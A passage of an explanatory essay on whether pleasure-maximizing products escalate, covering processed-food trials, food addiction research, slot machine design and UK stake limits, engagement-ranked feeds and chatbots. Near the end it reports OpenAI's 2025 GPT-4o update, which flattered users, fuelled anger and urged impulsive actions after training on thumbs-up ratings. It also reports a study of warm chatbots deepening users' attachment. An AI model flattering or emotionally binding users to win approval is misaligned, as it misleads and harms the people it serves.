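By this definition, 62% of the foods in an American government database were hyperpalatable. Fazzino's group later estimated that the share had risen from 49% in 1988 to 69% in 2018. People now come across such food more often, so the change is closer to escalation in frequency than in strength.

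However, the thresholds don't measure how much people enjoy the food, because Fazzino's team derived them from foods that earlier researchers had described as palatable. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* points out that a food's palatability changes with monotony and hunger, which an ingredient list can't capture. The rising share doesn't show that companies were trying to make food more pleasurable either, because these foods also tend to be cheap, convenient and slow to spoil.

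### Eating more without liking it more

Many hyperpalatable foods are also ultra-processed, made mostly from cheap industrial ingredients and additives. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reported the first randomized trial of how such food affects people's eating. Twenty adults lived in a hospital research unit for four weeks, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The meals offered on both diets had the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. People were served roughly twice as much as they needed and could eat as much of it as they liked.

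The 20 participants ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on the first and lost 0.9 kilograms on the second. Their pleasantness ratings for the two diets differed by only about 5 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. With so few people, a real difference of 10 points is still possible, so the trial doesn't show that they liked the diets equally. But it does make it unlikely that greater enjoyment explains all of the extra eating.

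The extra eating also didn't escalate. Daily intake fell by about 25 calories each day on the ultra-processed diet and hardly changed on the unprocessed diet, whereas rats with long access to cocaine take more over time. Boredom may explain the fall, since the menu repeated after a week. In the second week, people still ate 459 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet. Two weeks is also too short to rule out a slower rise.

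Eating speed and energy density explain the extra calories better than pleasure does. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in that diet had about 85% more calories per gram. The diet was also slightly lower in protein, but Hall and colleagues calculated that people eating more to get enough protein could explain at most half of the extra calories. HealthDay's *People on Unprocessed Diet Eat More Food But Fewer Calories* (2026) reports a reanalysis of the data by Jeffrey Brunstrom and colleagues, which found that people ate 57% more food by weight on the unprocessed diet because they filled up on fruit and vegetables.

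A Dutch trial isolated the effect of eating speed. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 people two diets for two weeks each. Both were about 95% ultra-processed, and the team chose foods that people liked equally, but one diet had textures that slow eating. People ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, and the gap stayed much the same throughout. Differences in liking didn't explain the gap. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, an 11-day trial, likewise found no sign that people later made up for eating less at slower meals.

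Another trial at Hall's institute compared four diets, each for a week, to separate the effects of energy density and hyperpalatability. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) presented interim results from 18 of a planned 36 people. The reported differences in intake were about 1,000, 630, 200 and 170 calories a day. The last three add up to the first, which suggests that energy density accounted for 630 calories of the total gap, hyperpalatable food for 200 and other aspects of processing for 170. Only the 1,000- and 630-calorie differences were statistically significant. Pleasantness ratings again didn't differ significantly, and neither did eating speed.

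The diets differed only modestly in hyperpalatability, though. Even the minimally processed meals got 53% of their calories from hyperpalatable foods, compared with 74% in the diet meant to be high in them. A larger difference might have had more effect.

Ultra-processed food doesn't always make people gain weight. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* reports a trial in which 55 English adults, who normally got at least half their calories from such food, spent eight weeks on each of two diets that followed official nutrition advice. They lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one.

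These trials measure how people eat while a diet is on offer. Escalation would also require the diet to change how much they want afterwards. A trial at Virginia Tech tested this. For two weeks, 27 people aged 18 to 25 got 81% of their calories from ultra-processed food, and for another two weeks they got none from it. The researchers fixed the calories in both periods and then offered a buffet breakfast. According to SciTechDaily's *Ultra-Processed Foods May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat*, the group as a whole ate no more after the ultra-processed diet, but those aged 18 to 21 did. That result would matter if it were replicated, but a difference found in part of a group of 27 could easily disappear in a larger study.

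The trials are also all too short to detect a change that takes years. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* lists trials of about 10 to 55 people, lasting from two days to eight weeks.

### Rats on bacon and cheesecake

Animal experiments can come closer to a lifetime of rich food. *Dopamine D2 receptors in addiction-like reward dysfunction and compulsive eating* (Johnson and Kenny, 2010) reports the best-known one, in which some rats could eat bacon, sausage, cheesecake, frosting and chocolate for 40 days. Eleven rats had access to these foods for 18 to 23 hours a day, eleven had access for one hour a day, and nine ate only standard chow. All had electrodes in the hypothalamus to track their reward thresholds.

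Rats with long access ate nearly twice as many calories as the others and became obese, and their thresholds rose steadily. The thresholds stayed high for at least two weeks after the rich food stopped, compared with about two days after cocaine in an earlier experiment. Rats with one hour a day ate about two-thirds of their calories in that hour, but their thresholds didn't change.

In a separate test, Johnson and Kenny taught rats that a light meant an electric shock to the feet. The light made rats from the chow and one-hour groups eat less of the rich food, but rats used to long access kept eating. This looks like persistence despite harm, although the light only predicted a shock, and the long-access rats had been eating less than the others to begin with.

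The raised thresholds are the best evidence that rich food can dull the reward system in general, but pleasure may not have caused them. In earlier experiments, researchers force-fed rats through a stomach tube until they gained about 200 grams. Those rats also worked less for brain stimulation until their weight returned to normal. Excess weight can therefore reduce responses to brain stimulation even when rats don't taste their food.

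Another part of the experiment shows that weight can't be the whole explanation. Johnson and Kenny used a virus to reduce the number of D2 receptors, a type of dopamine receptor, in the striatum of some rats. After only two weeks on the rich diet, these rats had raised thresholds and ignored the warning light. Rats with normal receptors on the same diet showed neither change, although they weighed about as much.

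But the rats with fewer receptors also ate no more than the others. If animals overeat to make up for lost pleasure, these rats should have eaten more, since their thresholds had risen. Johnson and Kenny suggest that two weeks may have been too short. But in the 40-day experiment, the long-access rats tended to eat less of the rich food over time. Johnson and Kenny thought the rats might have become tolerant to its taste, which would mean that they ate less as they became tolerant.

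Other animal results fit the addiction comparison poorly. *Gut microbes and food reward* describes studies in which rats on a high-fat diet pressed a lever less for food than lean rats did, and obese mice had a weaker preference for tasty food. Animals addicted to rich food should work harder for it. *Dopamine Signaling in reward-related behaviors* reports that mice bred without D2 receptors are lean, so losing these receptors doesn't by itself make an animal fat.

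### Who counts as addicted

In 2009, Ashley Gearhardt, William Corbin and Kelly Brownell introduced the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that applies the psychiatric criteria for drug dependence to eating. Respondents report, for example, whether they eat more than they planned, keep trying and failing to cut down, or feel unwell when they stop eating certain foods. Under the 2016 version, they qualify as having a food addiction if they report at least two of 11 symptoms and say that their eating causes significant distress or problems in daily life.

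*What Is the Evidence for “Food Addiction?”* (Gordon, Ariel-Donges and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates that 24.9% of people who are overweight or obese meet the criteria for food addiction, compared with 11.1% of people of healthy weight and 56.8% of those with binge eating disorder. In 2023, Gearhardt and colleagues estimated the rate at 14% in adults and 12% in children. The adult rate is about the same as for alcohol addiction. By these estimates, most people with obesity don't have a food addiction, so the concept can't explain most overeating.

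Gordon and colleagues reviewed 52 studies in people and animals and judged that 47 supported at least one characteristic of addiction. However, they included only studies designed to test the idea of food addiction. Twenty-one studies found evidence of changes in the brain's reward system and 12 found evidence of loss of control, but only one found evidence of continued eating in risky circumstances.

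The brain studies are also less conclusive than that count implies. In one by Gearhardt's group, women with more symptoms on the Yale scale showed more activity in reward-related regions while expecting a chocolate milkshake. But only two of the women met the full criteria for food addiction, so the study provides little evidence about people who do.

In 2025, Valerie Darcey, Kevin Hall and colleagues looked for a dopamine response to a milkshake, using the type of scan that detects responses to drugs. Among 50 adults, they found no significant response on average and no link between the response and body fat. The milkshake may have caused a modest release of dopamine that the scan missed, but any release was probably much smaller than the response to many addictive drugs. The results also don't show how much anyone enjoyed the drink, because dopamine isn't a measure of liking.

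The German psychiatrist Johannes Hebebrand and colleagues argued in 2014 that "eating addiction" would be a better name than "food addiction". Nobody had found an ingredient that acts on people the way nicotine or heroin does, and people who overeat usually eat many different foods. They thought people might become addicted to the behaviour of eating but not to a substance. The British psychologist Graham Finlayson objected in 2017 to treating overeating as an addiction at all. He argued that this turns ordinary overeating for pleasure into a medical condition, and that the symptoms on the Yale scale overlap heavily with those of binge eating.

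Gearhardt and Alexandra DiFeliceantonio replied to the first objection in 2022 by comparing highly processed food with cigarettes. In 1988, the US Surgeon General had concluded that tobacco was addictive mainly because people use it compulsively and work to get more, and because it affects the brain. Gearhardt and DiFeliceantonio argue that processed food meets the same criteria. They also argue that the product matters more than any one ingredient, because manufacturers combine fat and refined carbohydrate at levels rarely found in nature and in forms the body absorbs quickly. One weakness of the comparison is that researchers have shown nicotine to be addictive by itself, but know of no equivalent in food.

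Whichever side is right, someone can meet those tests, or score as addicted on the Yale scale, without having developed tolerance. Getting less enjoyment than before from the same amount of food is one of the scale's 11 symptoms, but people can qualify without it. Someone who reports it may instead have tired of particular foods, or may remember earlier meals as better than they were.

Sugar experiments with rats provide clearer evidence of rising intake. In 2001, Carlo Colantuoni, Bartley Hoebel and colleagues deprived rats of food for 12 hours a day and gave them glucose solution and chow for the other 12. Within ten days the rats had doubled their glucose intake. In a later experiment, a drug that blocks opioid receptors made sugar-bingeing rats tremble and chatter their teeth, as rats do in opioid withdrawal. But Margaret Westwater and colleagues reviewed this research in 2016 and found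 that the addiction-like behaviour appeared only when rats had intermittent access to sugar. The rats may have learned to drink as much as possible while they could, even if each mouthful gave them as much pleasure as before.

The human feeding trials show that people can overeat without first developing tolerance. People ate hundreds of extra calories from the first week, before repeated exposure could have dulled their pleasure much. They also ate more when the food was softer, even when they liked the softer and firmer versions equally. None of these trials tested whether people came to enjoy the same portion less, or whether a larger one restored the pleasure.

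Wanting could also grow without tolerance. Gordon and colleagues describe an experiment on people with obesity and moderate binge eating, in which a drug that blocks opioid receptors reduced their motivation to get high-calorie food but not how much they liked it. If their eating depends mainly on that motivation, making the food less delicious might not make them eat much less.

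## Gambling machines and engineered repetition

Playing a slot machine doesn't fill people up the way eating does, and players can start another spin every few seconds until their money runs out. The machine's owner earns more the longer people play. Slot machines are therefore a good test of what happens when a business maximizes repetition, whether or not people enjoy it.

On each spin, a program picks a random number that decides where the reels stop. The chance of winning is the same on every spin, regardless of earlier results. Psychologists call this a random-ratio schedule, a form of variable-ratio schedule, in which a response is rewarded after an unpredictable number of tries. If one spin in five wins on average, about 11% of ten-spin sequences will have no wins, and the next spin will still have a one-in-five chance. A losing streak therefore gives a player no reason to stop or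 to continue, and the player can't tell from it whether the machine has stopped paying.

Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, had students click for money on a simple simulated machine that paid out about one time in five. After 300 clicks, the wins stopped without warning. Many of the students who reached that point clicked more than 100 additional times, losing five cents a click from money they had already earned.

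The return to player is the share of all stakes that a machine pays back in the long run, and the house keeps the rest. Someone who bets £1 a spin at 600 spins an hour on a machine with a 95% return stakes £600 an hour and loses £30 on average. At 1,200 spins an hour, the average loss is £60. The average loss is the same whether the machine pays many small prizes or a few large ones, although the result of any one hour can be very different.

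Prediction errors explain part of the appeal of gambling machines. If a £1 spin pays £4.75 one time in five, an experienced player should expect to get back 95p. A win then pays £3.80 more than expected, and a loss 95p less. A predictable reward stops being surprising as a person learns to expect it, but here every win remains a surprise. The errors cancel out on average, though, so the learned value of a spin stops rising at 95p. Since a spin costs more than that, someone who learned only from the money would quit.

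### Speed, small wins and near misses

Speed raises losses if people play for the same length of time, but this arithmetic doesn't show that speed makes them want to play more. In 2006, Robert Ladouceur and Serge Sévigny reported an experiment in which 43 people played games lasting either 5 or 15 seconds. Those with the faster game played more rounds and underestimated the number by more, but they were no more motivated to play.

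Louise Sharpe, Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues tested modified gambling machines with 779 players in Sydney's pubs and clubs. They reported in 2005 that slowing the spins from 3.5 to 5 seconds had little effect on how people gambled, but that people played for less time and lost less when the maximum bet was cut from $10 to $1.

Many modern slot machines let people bet on several lines of symbols at once. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost five cents, but the machine plays sounds and animations much like those for a real win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

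Betting on many lines makes such outcomes common. If each of 20 lines had an independent one-in-ten chance of paying something, at least one would pay on 88% of spins. The player's long-run loss would be the same as if they had bet all 20 cents on one line, which would pay only 10% of the time.

Most multiline slot players bet on the maximum number of lines, which gives them more disguised losses than real wins, according to *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*. The paper describes an experiment by Mike Dixon and colleagues in which novices' skin conductance, a measure of arousal based on sweating, rose as much after disguised losses as after wins. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a review of 51 studies by Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017), cites five in which players overestimated how often they had won. It also cites one in which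 disguised losses made a game more enjoyable and increased people's motivation to play.

The cheerful sounds that machines play after disguised losses seem to cause some of the confusion between losses and wins. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, replaced these sounds with a negative one. Players then reacted more as they did to ordinary losses, and under some conditions they also gave lower estimates of how often they had won. A disguised loss can therefore make a game feel more rewarding without the machine paying out more.

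The evidence on near misses is less consistent. A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. It doesn't help predict the next spin. Some machines show near misses more often than chance alone would produce. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses encourage people to play and cost the owner nothing.

In the review by Barton and colleagues, 10 of the 11 studies that measured arousal found that near misses increased it, and several studies found that near misses made people keener to continue. Six of nine studies also found near misses less pleasant than other outcomes. An event that feels worse than an ordinary loss but makes people keener to play would be a clear example of wanting without liking.

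Palmer (2022), in *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling*, repeated this research and again found that near misses increased people's motivation, but this time people rated them as more pleasant than other losses. A second experiment confirmed this. In further experiments, people spun faster after a near miss and bet more on the next spin. Each experiment had 148 to 172 participants, and the team registered its predictions in advance, according to Palmer (2023).

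It is much less clear that near misses make people play for longer. In one of the best-known experiments, people kept playing longer after the wins had stopped if they continued to see near misses. Pisklak and colleagues found a flaw in its design. In the first part, a near miss had come before every win and signaled a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, whereas near misses on a real machine don't predict wins.

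In experiments with pigeons and students, Pisklak and colleagues replaced wins with either near misses or more obvious losses. The type of loss made no significant difference to how long either group continued. But another of their experiments suggests that this kind of test isn't very sensitive. Pigeons pecked eagerly at a signal that had come with food, yet showing it more often didn't make them work longer once the food had stopped. Near misses may briefly encourage the next bet without extending the session, or they may extend it in a way these tests can't detect.

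Gambling sites offer the same basic game with many themes, and this novelty could be another way to keep people playing. Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product*, gave 990 people a £5 bonus that they could keep or gamble. Some could switch between four themes, and others had only one. Having a choice of themes didn't make people play longer or feel more inclined to play again. But people played only 18 spins on average, which may be too few for anyone to tire of a theme, and the researchers had excluded people with the most severe gambling problems.

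### Playing to keep playing

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). The designers talked about increasing "time on device". They removed interruptions by replacing levers with buttons and coins with credits, and made seats and screens comfortable enough for long sessions. Many regular players preferred frequent small payouts to rare jackpots, so the designers built machines that paid out that way.

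One of these players, Mollie, told Schüll that she played "to stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters", not to win. Others described losing awareness of time, money and their own bodies. They valued winnings mainly as a way to play longer.

These accounts suggest that people can want to continue without caring much about winning, but they don't show that such players get no pleasure from the machine. Many of the players Schüll interviewed had serious gambling problems, so they weren't typical customers. Forgetting one's worries may also feel good. Dixon's group, which calls this absorbed state "dark flow", has found that people experience more of it on multi-line games. In 2019 the group reported that more absorbed players also enjoyed slots more. For depressed players, the pleasure may come mostly from relief.

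Absorption also affects how play is likely to escalate. A player with £60 to lose, betting £1 a spin at 600 spins an hour with a 95% return, can expect the money to last about two hours. At £2 a spin, it would last about one. A player who wants to stay in the zone therefore has a reason to play longer or more often but not to raise the stake, while one who plays for the thrill of winning has more reason to raise it. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* cites experiments in which larger wins produced larger rises in skin conductance.

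### Uncertainty as a cause of wanting

Robinson and Berridge describe a way that gambling might increase wanting without a drug. Rats were more attracted to a cue that predicted food half the time than to one that predicted it every time. Exposure to uncertain rewards also made rats later respond more strongly to amphetamine and take more of it. Repeated uncertainty seems to sensitize some of the same dopamine circuits that drugs do.

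If slot machines have this effect on people, a machine with fixed odds could make them want to play more and more even though the prizes never improve. Making the machine more generous or more predictable might make it less compelling. Such an effect would also show whether an activity alone can sensitize the system, which was unclear from the Parkinson's patients who began gambling while taking dopamine drugs.

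The evidence in people is weaker. Robinson and Berridge cite research in which amphetamine released more dopamine in problem gamblers than in other people. That fits the theory, but the gamblers might have been different before they ever gambled. To show that gambling caused the difference, researchers would have to measure dopamine responses in people before they start gambling and again after months of regular play. Another important limitation is that the rats in the experiments, unlike gamblers, didn't have to pay for their chance of food.

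### How many players escalate

Gambling can escalate through larger stakes, faster play, longer sessions or more frequent ones. Company records can track all of these better than people's memories can. In 2008, Debi LaPlante and colleagues reported on more than 40,000 people who had recently joined an online sports betting site. On the whole, these customers soon placed fewer and smaller bets. Some heavily involved customers who bet on events in progress did not cut back in this way.

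The novelty apparently wore off for most of these customers, and they bet less. People who were escalating to recover a fading pleasure would have bet more. Sports betting is slower than slots, though, and one company's records can't show whether customers moved their money to another.

Online casino records show a large gap between typical and heavy players. Richard LaBrie and colleagues (2008) studied 4,222 customers over two years. The median customer played about once a fortnight and placed 49 bets of €4 per day of play. The most active 5% played about every fifth day and typically placed 188 bets of €25. These averages don't show whether the heavy players started with small bets and escalated or bet heavily from the beginning.

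Gamblers may raise their stakes for reasons other than fading pleasure. A player trying to win back losses may double the stake after each loss, so that after losing £1, £2, £4, £8 and £16 they bet £32. This can happen within a few minutes, while they enjoy the game as much as before. Studies of arousal have had mixed results. Barton and colleagues cite one in which problem gamblers' skin conductance rose less than other people's when they won, as expected if they had developed tolerance. But an older study found that problem gamblers were much more aroused than others in a casino. Neither study measured the same people before and after their problems began, so neither shows whether their arousal had faded.

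Defenders of gambling point out that most people never develop a problem. *Britain is gambling less than you think*, from the free-market think tank the Institute of Economic Affairs, puts the rate of problem gambling among British adults at 0.3–0.7% since 1999, even though the internet has made gambling much easier. In 2005 one researcher predicted that the rate might triple or quadruple. The institute concludes that availability has much less effect than critics assume.

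The steady rate is good evidence against a general slide into addiction, but weaker evidence that the games are harmless. The institute also reports that fewer people now gamble, so if the share of all adults with a problem has stayed the same, the share of gamblers with a problem has risen. The rate also depends on the survey. The official Gambling Survey for Great Britain put it at 2.4% in 2025, although Racing Post's *Are you a man aged 55 or older?* argues that this survey exaggerates harm. Among people who play slots, casino games or bingo online, the rate is 8.7%, according to the UK government's *New £2 maximum stake for under 25s playing online slots*.

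Another argument is that the machines attract people who are already vulnerable rather than making them vulnerable. In 2012 Wendy Slutske and colleagues reported on about 940 New Zealanders followed from early childhood. Those whom observers had rated as impulsive and emotionally uncontrolled at age three were more than twice as likely as well-adjusted children to have gambling problems as adults. Some of the vulnerability clearly comes before the gambling, but a machine could still turn it into a serious problem. Similarly, most people who try heroin don't become addicted, but heroin still contributes to the addiction of those who do.

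Newall and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths that seems to support the sceptics. Among more than 40,000 online gamblers, eight design features explained only 7.7% of the variation in how many bets people placed. But that figure describes differences between players. If nearly every game is fast, speed can't explain why one person plays more than another, even if slower games would make everyone play less.

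### Limits on speed and stakes

Since October 2021, online slots in Britain have had to leave at least 2.5 seconds between spins. The rules also banned autoplay, buttons that cut a spin short, and celebratory effects for payouts smaller than the stake. In 2025 the government added a maximum stake of £5 a spin, or £2 for people aged 18 to 24. At these limits, a player aged 25 or over can make 1,440 spins and stake £7,200 an hour. With a 95% return, the expected loss at that pace is £360 an hour, or £144 for the younger group.

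The table compares the six months before and after the 2021 rules, using the Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023). For the stake limits, it compares the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, using the Commission's *Market overview* (2026).

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 rules | Sessions lasting over an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| 2021 rules | Sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
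| 2021 rules | Spins above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 2021 rules | Accounts losing over £1,000 a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 2025 limits | Spins per session | 136 | 124 |
| 2025 limits | Players' losses per session | £4.01 | £3.82 |
| 2025 limits | Players' losses on slots in the quarter | about £690 million | £773 million |

After the 2021 rules, a smaller share of sessions were long, but the number of long sessions still rose by about 6% because people played more often. The Commission found no significant loss of enjoyment. If that is right, the fastest play had made people gamble more without making the games more fun. However, the survey covered only about 300 slots players at a time. Several companies had also made similar changes voluntarily before the rules, and the pandemic was changing how people gambled, so the comparison can't isolate the rules' effect.

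The stake limits didn't stop total losses from growing. Losses per spin rose by about 5% and losses per active account by about 6%. People betting below the limit may have raised their stakes, or the games may have kept a larger share of the money bet. Some companies also changed how they define a session, so the fall in losses per session is hard to interpret. But the government aimed to prevent extreme losses, and average losses can rise even if extreme ones become rarer. The Gambling Commission says an official evaluation that covers the stake limits should produce its first findings by the end of 2026.

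Britain will limit physical machines further from June 2027. New machines in the higher-stakes Category B must then have time and loss limits, show players how much they have won or lost overall, and leave out features that speed up play, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*. Existing machines are exempt, so researchers could compare the two kinds while both are in use. They would need to assign players at random, because people who want to play fast may choose the older machines.

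## Recommendation feeds and chatbots tuned to momentary approval

A social media feed or chatbot can learn from what each user clicks, watches or praises, whereas a slot machine offers every player the same odds. If maximizing pleasure moment by moment leads to escalation, such a program could escalate without anyone at the company planning it, by offering something stronger or newer whenever the old material stopped getting results. The kind of material it escalated would depend on which results the company measures.

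### What the programs count

In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, retweet it or stay on it for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

Most of these signals reflect wanting more than liking. People click on a headline before they know whether they will enjoy the article. They may watch a video to the end because it is fun, or because they are waiting to see what happens. Pressing a like button is closer to reporting pleasure, although people also press it to support a friend. Asking users afterwards whether they enjoyed something would be a better measure, but companies rarely have those answers.

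In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Users then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. But users were only slightly more likely to say they wanted to see tweets like the ones it chose (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they were less likely to say so about political tweets (by 0.18). The algorithm's choices made readers angrier (by 0.27) but also a little happier (by 0.12).

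When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger, more happiness, and fewer tweets from users' political opponents. People may want to see news that upsets them, so even what they say they want doesn't measure liking directly. The audit sampled each feed only once, so it can't show whether enjoyment fades.

### Simulated users whose tastes change

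In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) simulated a program that recommended one item per round to a user whose tastes changed in up to three ways. Mere exposure moved the user's taste towards whatever the program showed. Operant conditioning moved it towards items that were better than the user expected and away from disappointing ones. Hedonic adaptation gradually returned it to a fixed baseline.

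A toy version with made-up numbers shows how adaptation limits the other effects. Suppose a user has no interest in sport, so their baseline is 0, and the program shows them only sport, which sits at 10. If each round exposure moves their interest 10% of the way towards 10 and adaptation moves it 1% of the way back to 0, it settles at about 9.1. If the two rates are equal, it settles at 5.

This kind of adaptation can't cause escalation, because the drift is the same whatever the program shows, and a rest doesn't reverse it. The operant-conditioning users behaved more like people on a hedonic treadmill, since they compared each item with a running average of their past ratings. When the program always picked the item with the highest predicted rating, their interest grew until their expectations caught up. Then a slight disappointment made them increasingly bored until their expectations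 fell. Curmei and colleagues know of no evidence that real people go through such cycles.

The simulations also showed how a company's measurements can mislead it. If tastes are fixed, the best trade-off between high ratings and variety comes from a rule that favours high-scoring items but sometimes picks others. Curmei and colleagues compared this rule with one that recommended only items in the direction the user's taste had just moved. For users subject to mere exposure, the second rule achieved both higher ratings and more variety, because it kept pushing their tastes somewhere new. A company tracking ratings and variety would count that as an improvement, even if users would not have wanted their tastes changed.

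### Spending more time than intended

In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021, *Digital Addiction*) recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day, a drop of 39%. They still used them for 19 fewer minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 fewer in the next three, so using the apps less for a while had weakened the habit.

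Other participants got a tool for setting daily time limits that they usually couldn't override on the spot. Nobody paid them to use it, but 78% set limits that constrained them, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model and estimated that people would use these apps 31% less if they had no self-control problems.

The experiment also tested Becker and Murphy's theory that addicts foresee the consequences of their consumption. Participants learned about the payments three weeks in advance, so someone with foresight would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. Their early reduction was only 12% of what the model predicted for people who took their habits fully into account. They acted myopically even though they understood the habit well enough to predict correctly that the payments would have a lasting effect.

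Losing the hour doesn't seem to have reduced their pleasure much. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, reports that the payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people concentrated better. Happiness didn't change significantly. Perhaps that part of their scrolling gave them little pleasure, or they replaced it with something equally pleasant. Nobody asked them how much they enjoyed the apps before and after the break, so the experiment can't show whether the break restored any enjoyment.

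The study offers little support for general escalation, because use in the comparison group stayed fairly steady for three months. But these adults already had established habits, and short videos have become much more common since 2020.

### More extreme, or more of the same?

Feeds might also escalate by showing more extreme material. Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading viewers towards political extremism. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues in which the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. That result concerns people's attitudes, so the content could still have become more extreme.

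European regulators are more worried about repetition. In a preliminary finding against TikTok, they objected that it shows people clips similar to those they have watched or liked, including clips about weight loss and mental health struggles. According to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, they want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users explicitly say they want. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". A user who is repeatedly shown weight-loss videos sees the same theme more often, but the videos needn't become more intense and may never have been pleasant to watch.

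In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It drew on the company's internal data, published research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction. It faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*.

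A March 2026 decision in the United States, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, went further, holding Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, according to Allcott and colleagues. None of these findings depends on users enjoying the apps less than they used to. The Commission's indicators measure use, and someone could open an app 100 times a day and still enjoy it as much as ever.

### The flattering update

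Chatbot companies can ask users directly whether they approve of a reply by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. During training, a program scores the model's replies, and the model becomes more likely to give replies that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check. The small number of users who tried the new model before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers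 felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-up rates a single reply, so training a model on it doesn't take into account how a month of such replies would feel. In that respect the model resembles a myopic optimizer, even though approval is closer to liking than watch time is.

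OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could find out whether people get tired of flattery. It also published no figures from its user tests and describes its explanation as an early assessment. The company might have had the same trouble even if pleasure never faded, since people can enjoy compliments and still not want an adviser who flatters them.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured liking, dose and adaptation in one experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a language model's internal activity to make five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after every conversation.

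In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. It shrank at least as much because people got used to the cold versions as because they tired of the warm ones. The warm versions' ratings fell by only 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points in total, and the cold versions' ratings rose by slightly more than that.

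People still became more attached. Each week they rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and their sadness increased whichever version they used, but faster with the warmer ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access, so part of it may have been a reaction to the ending. After the month, those who had talked to warm versions were also about 6 points more interested in seeking companionship from AI. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

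Kirk and colleagues sorted people by whether their liking and their sadness at parting had increased.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Sadness did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The study treats the 23% of people in the top-right quadrant as showing signs of dependency. That figure alone is weak evidence, because about a quarter of people would have ended up there if both measures had changed at random. The comparison between versions is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to them. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more fell into that group. But sadness at a parting isn't the same as compulsive use, and the experiment's schedule limited how long people could talk.

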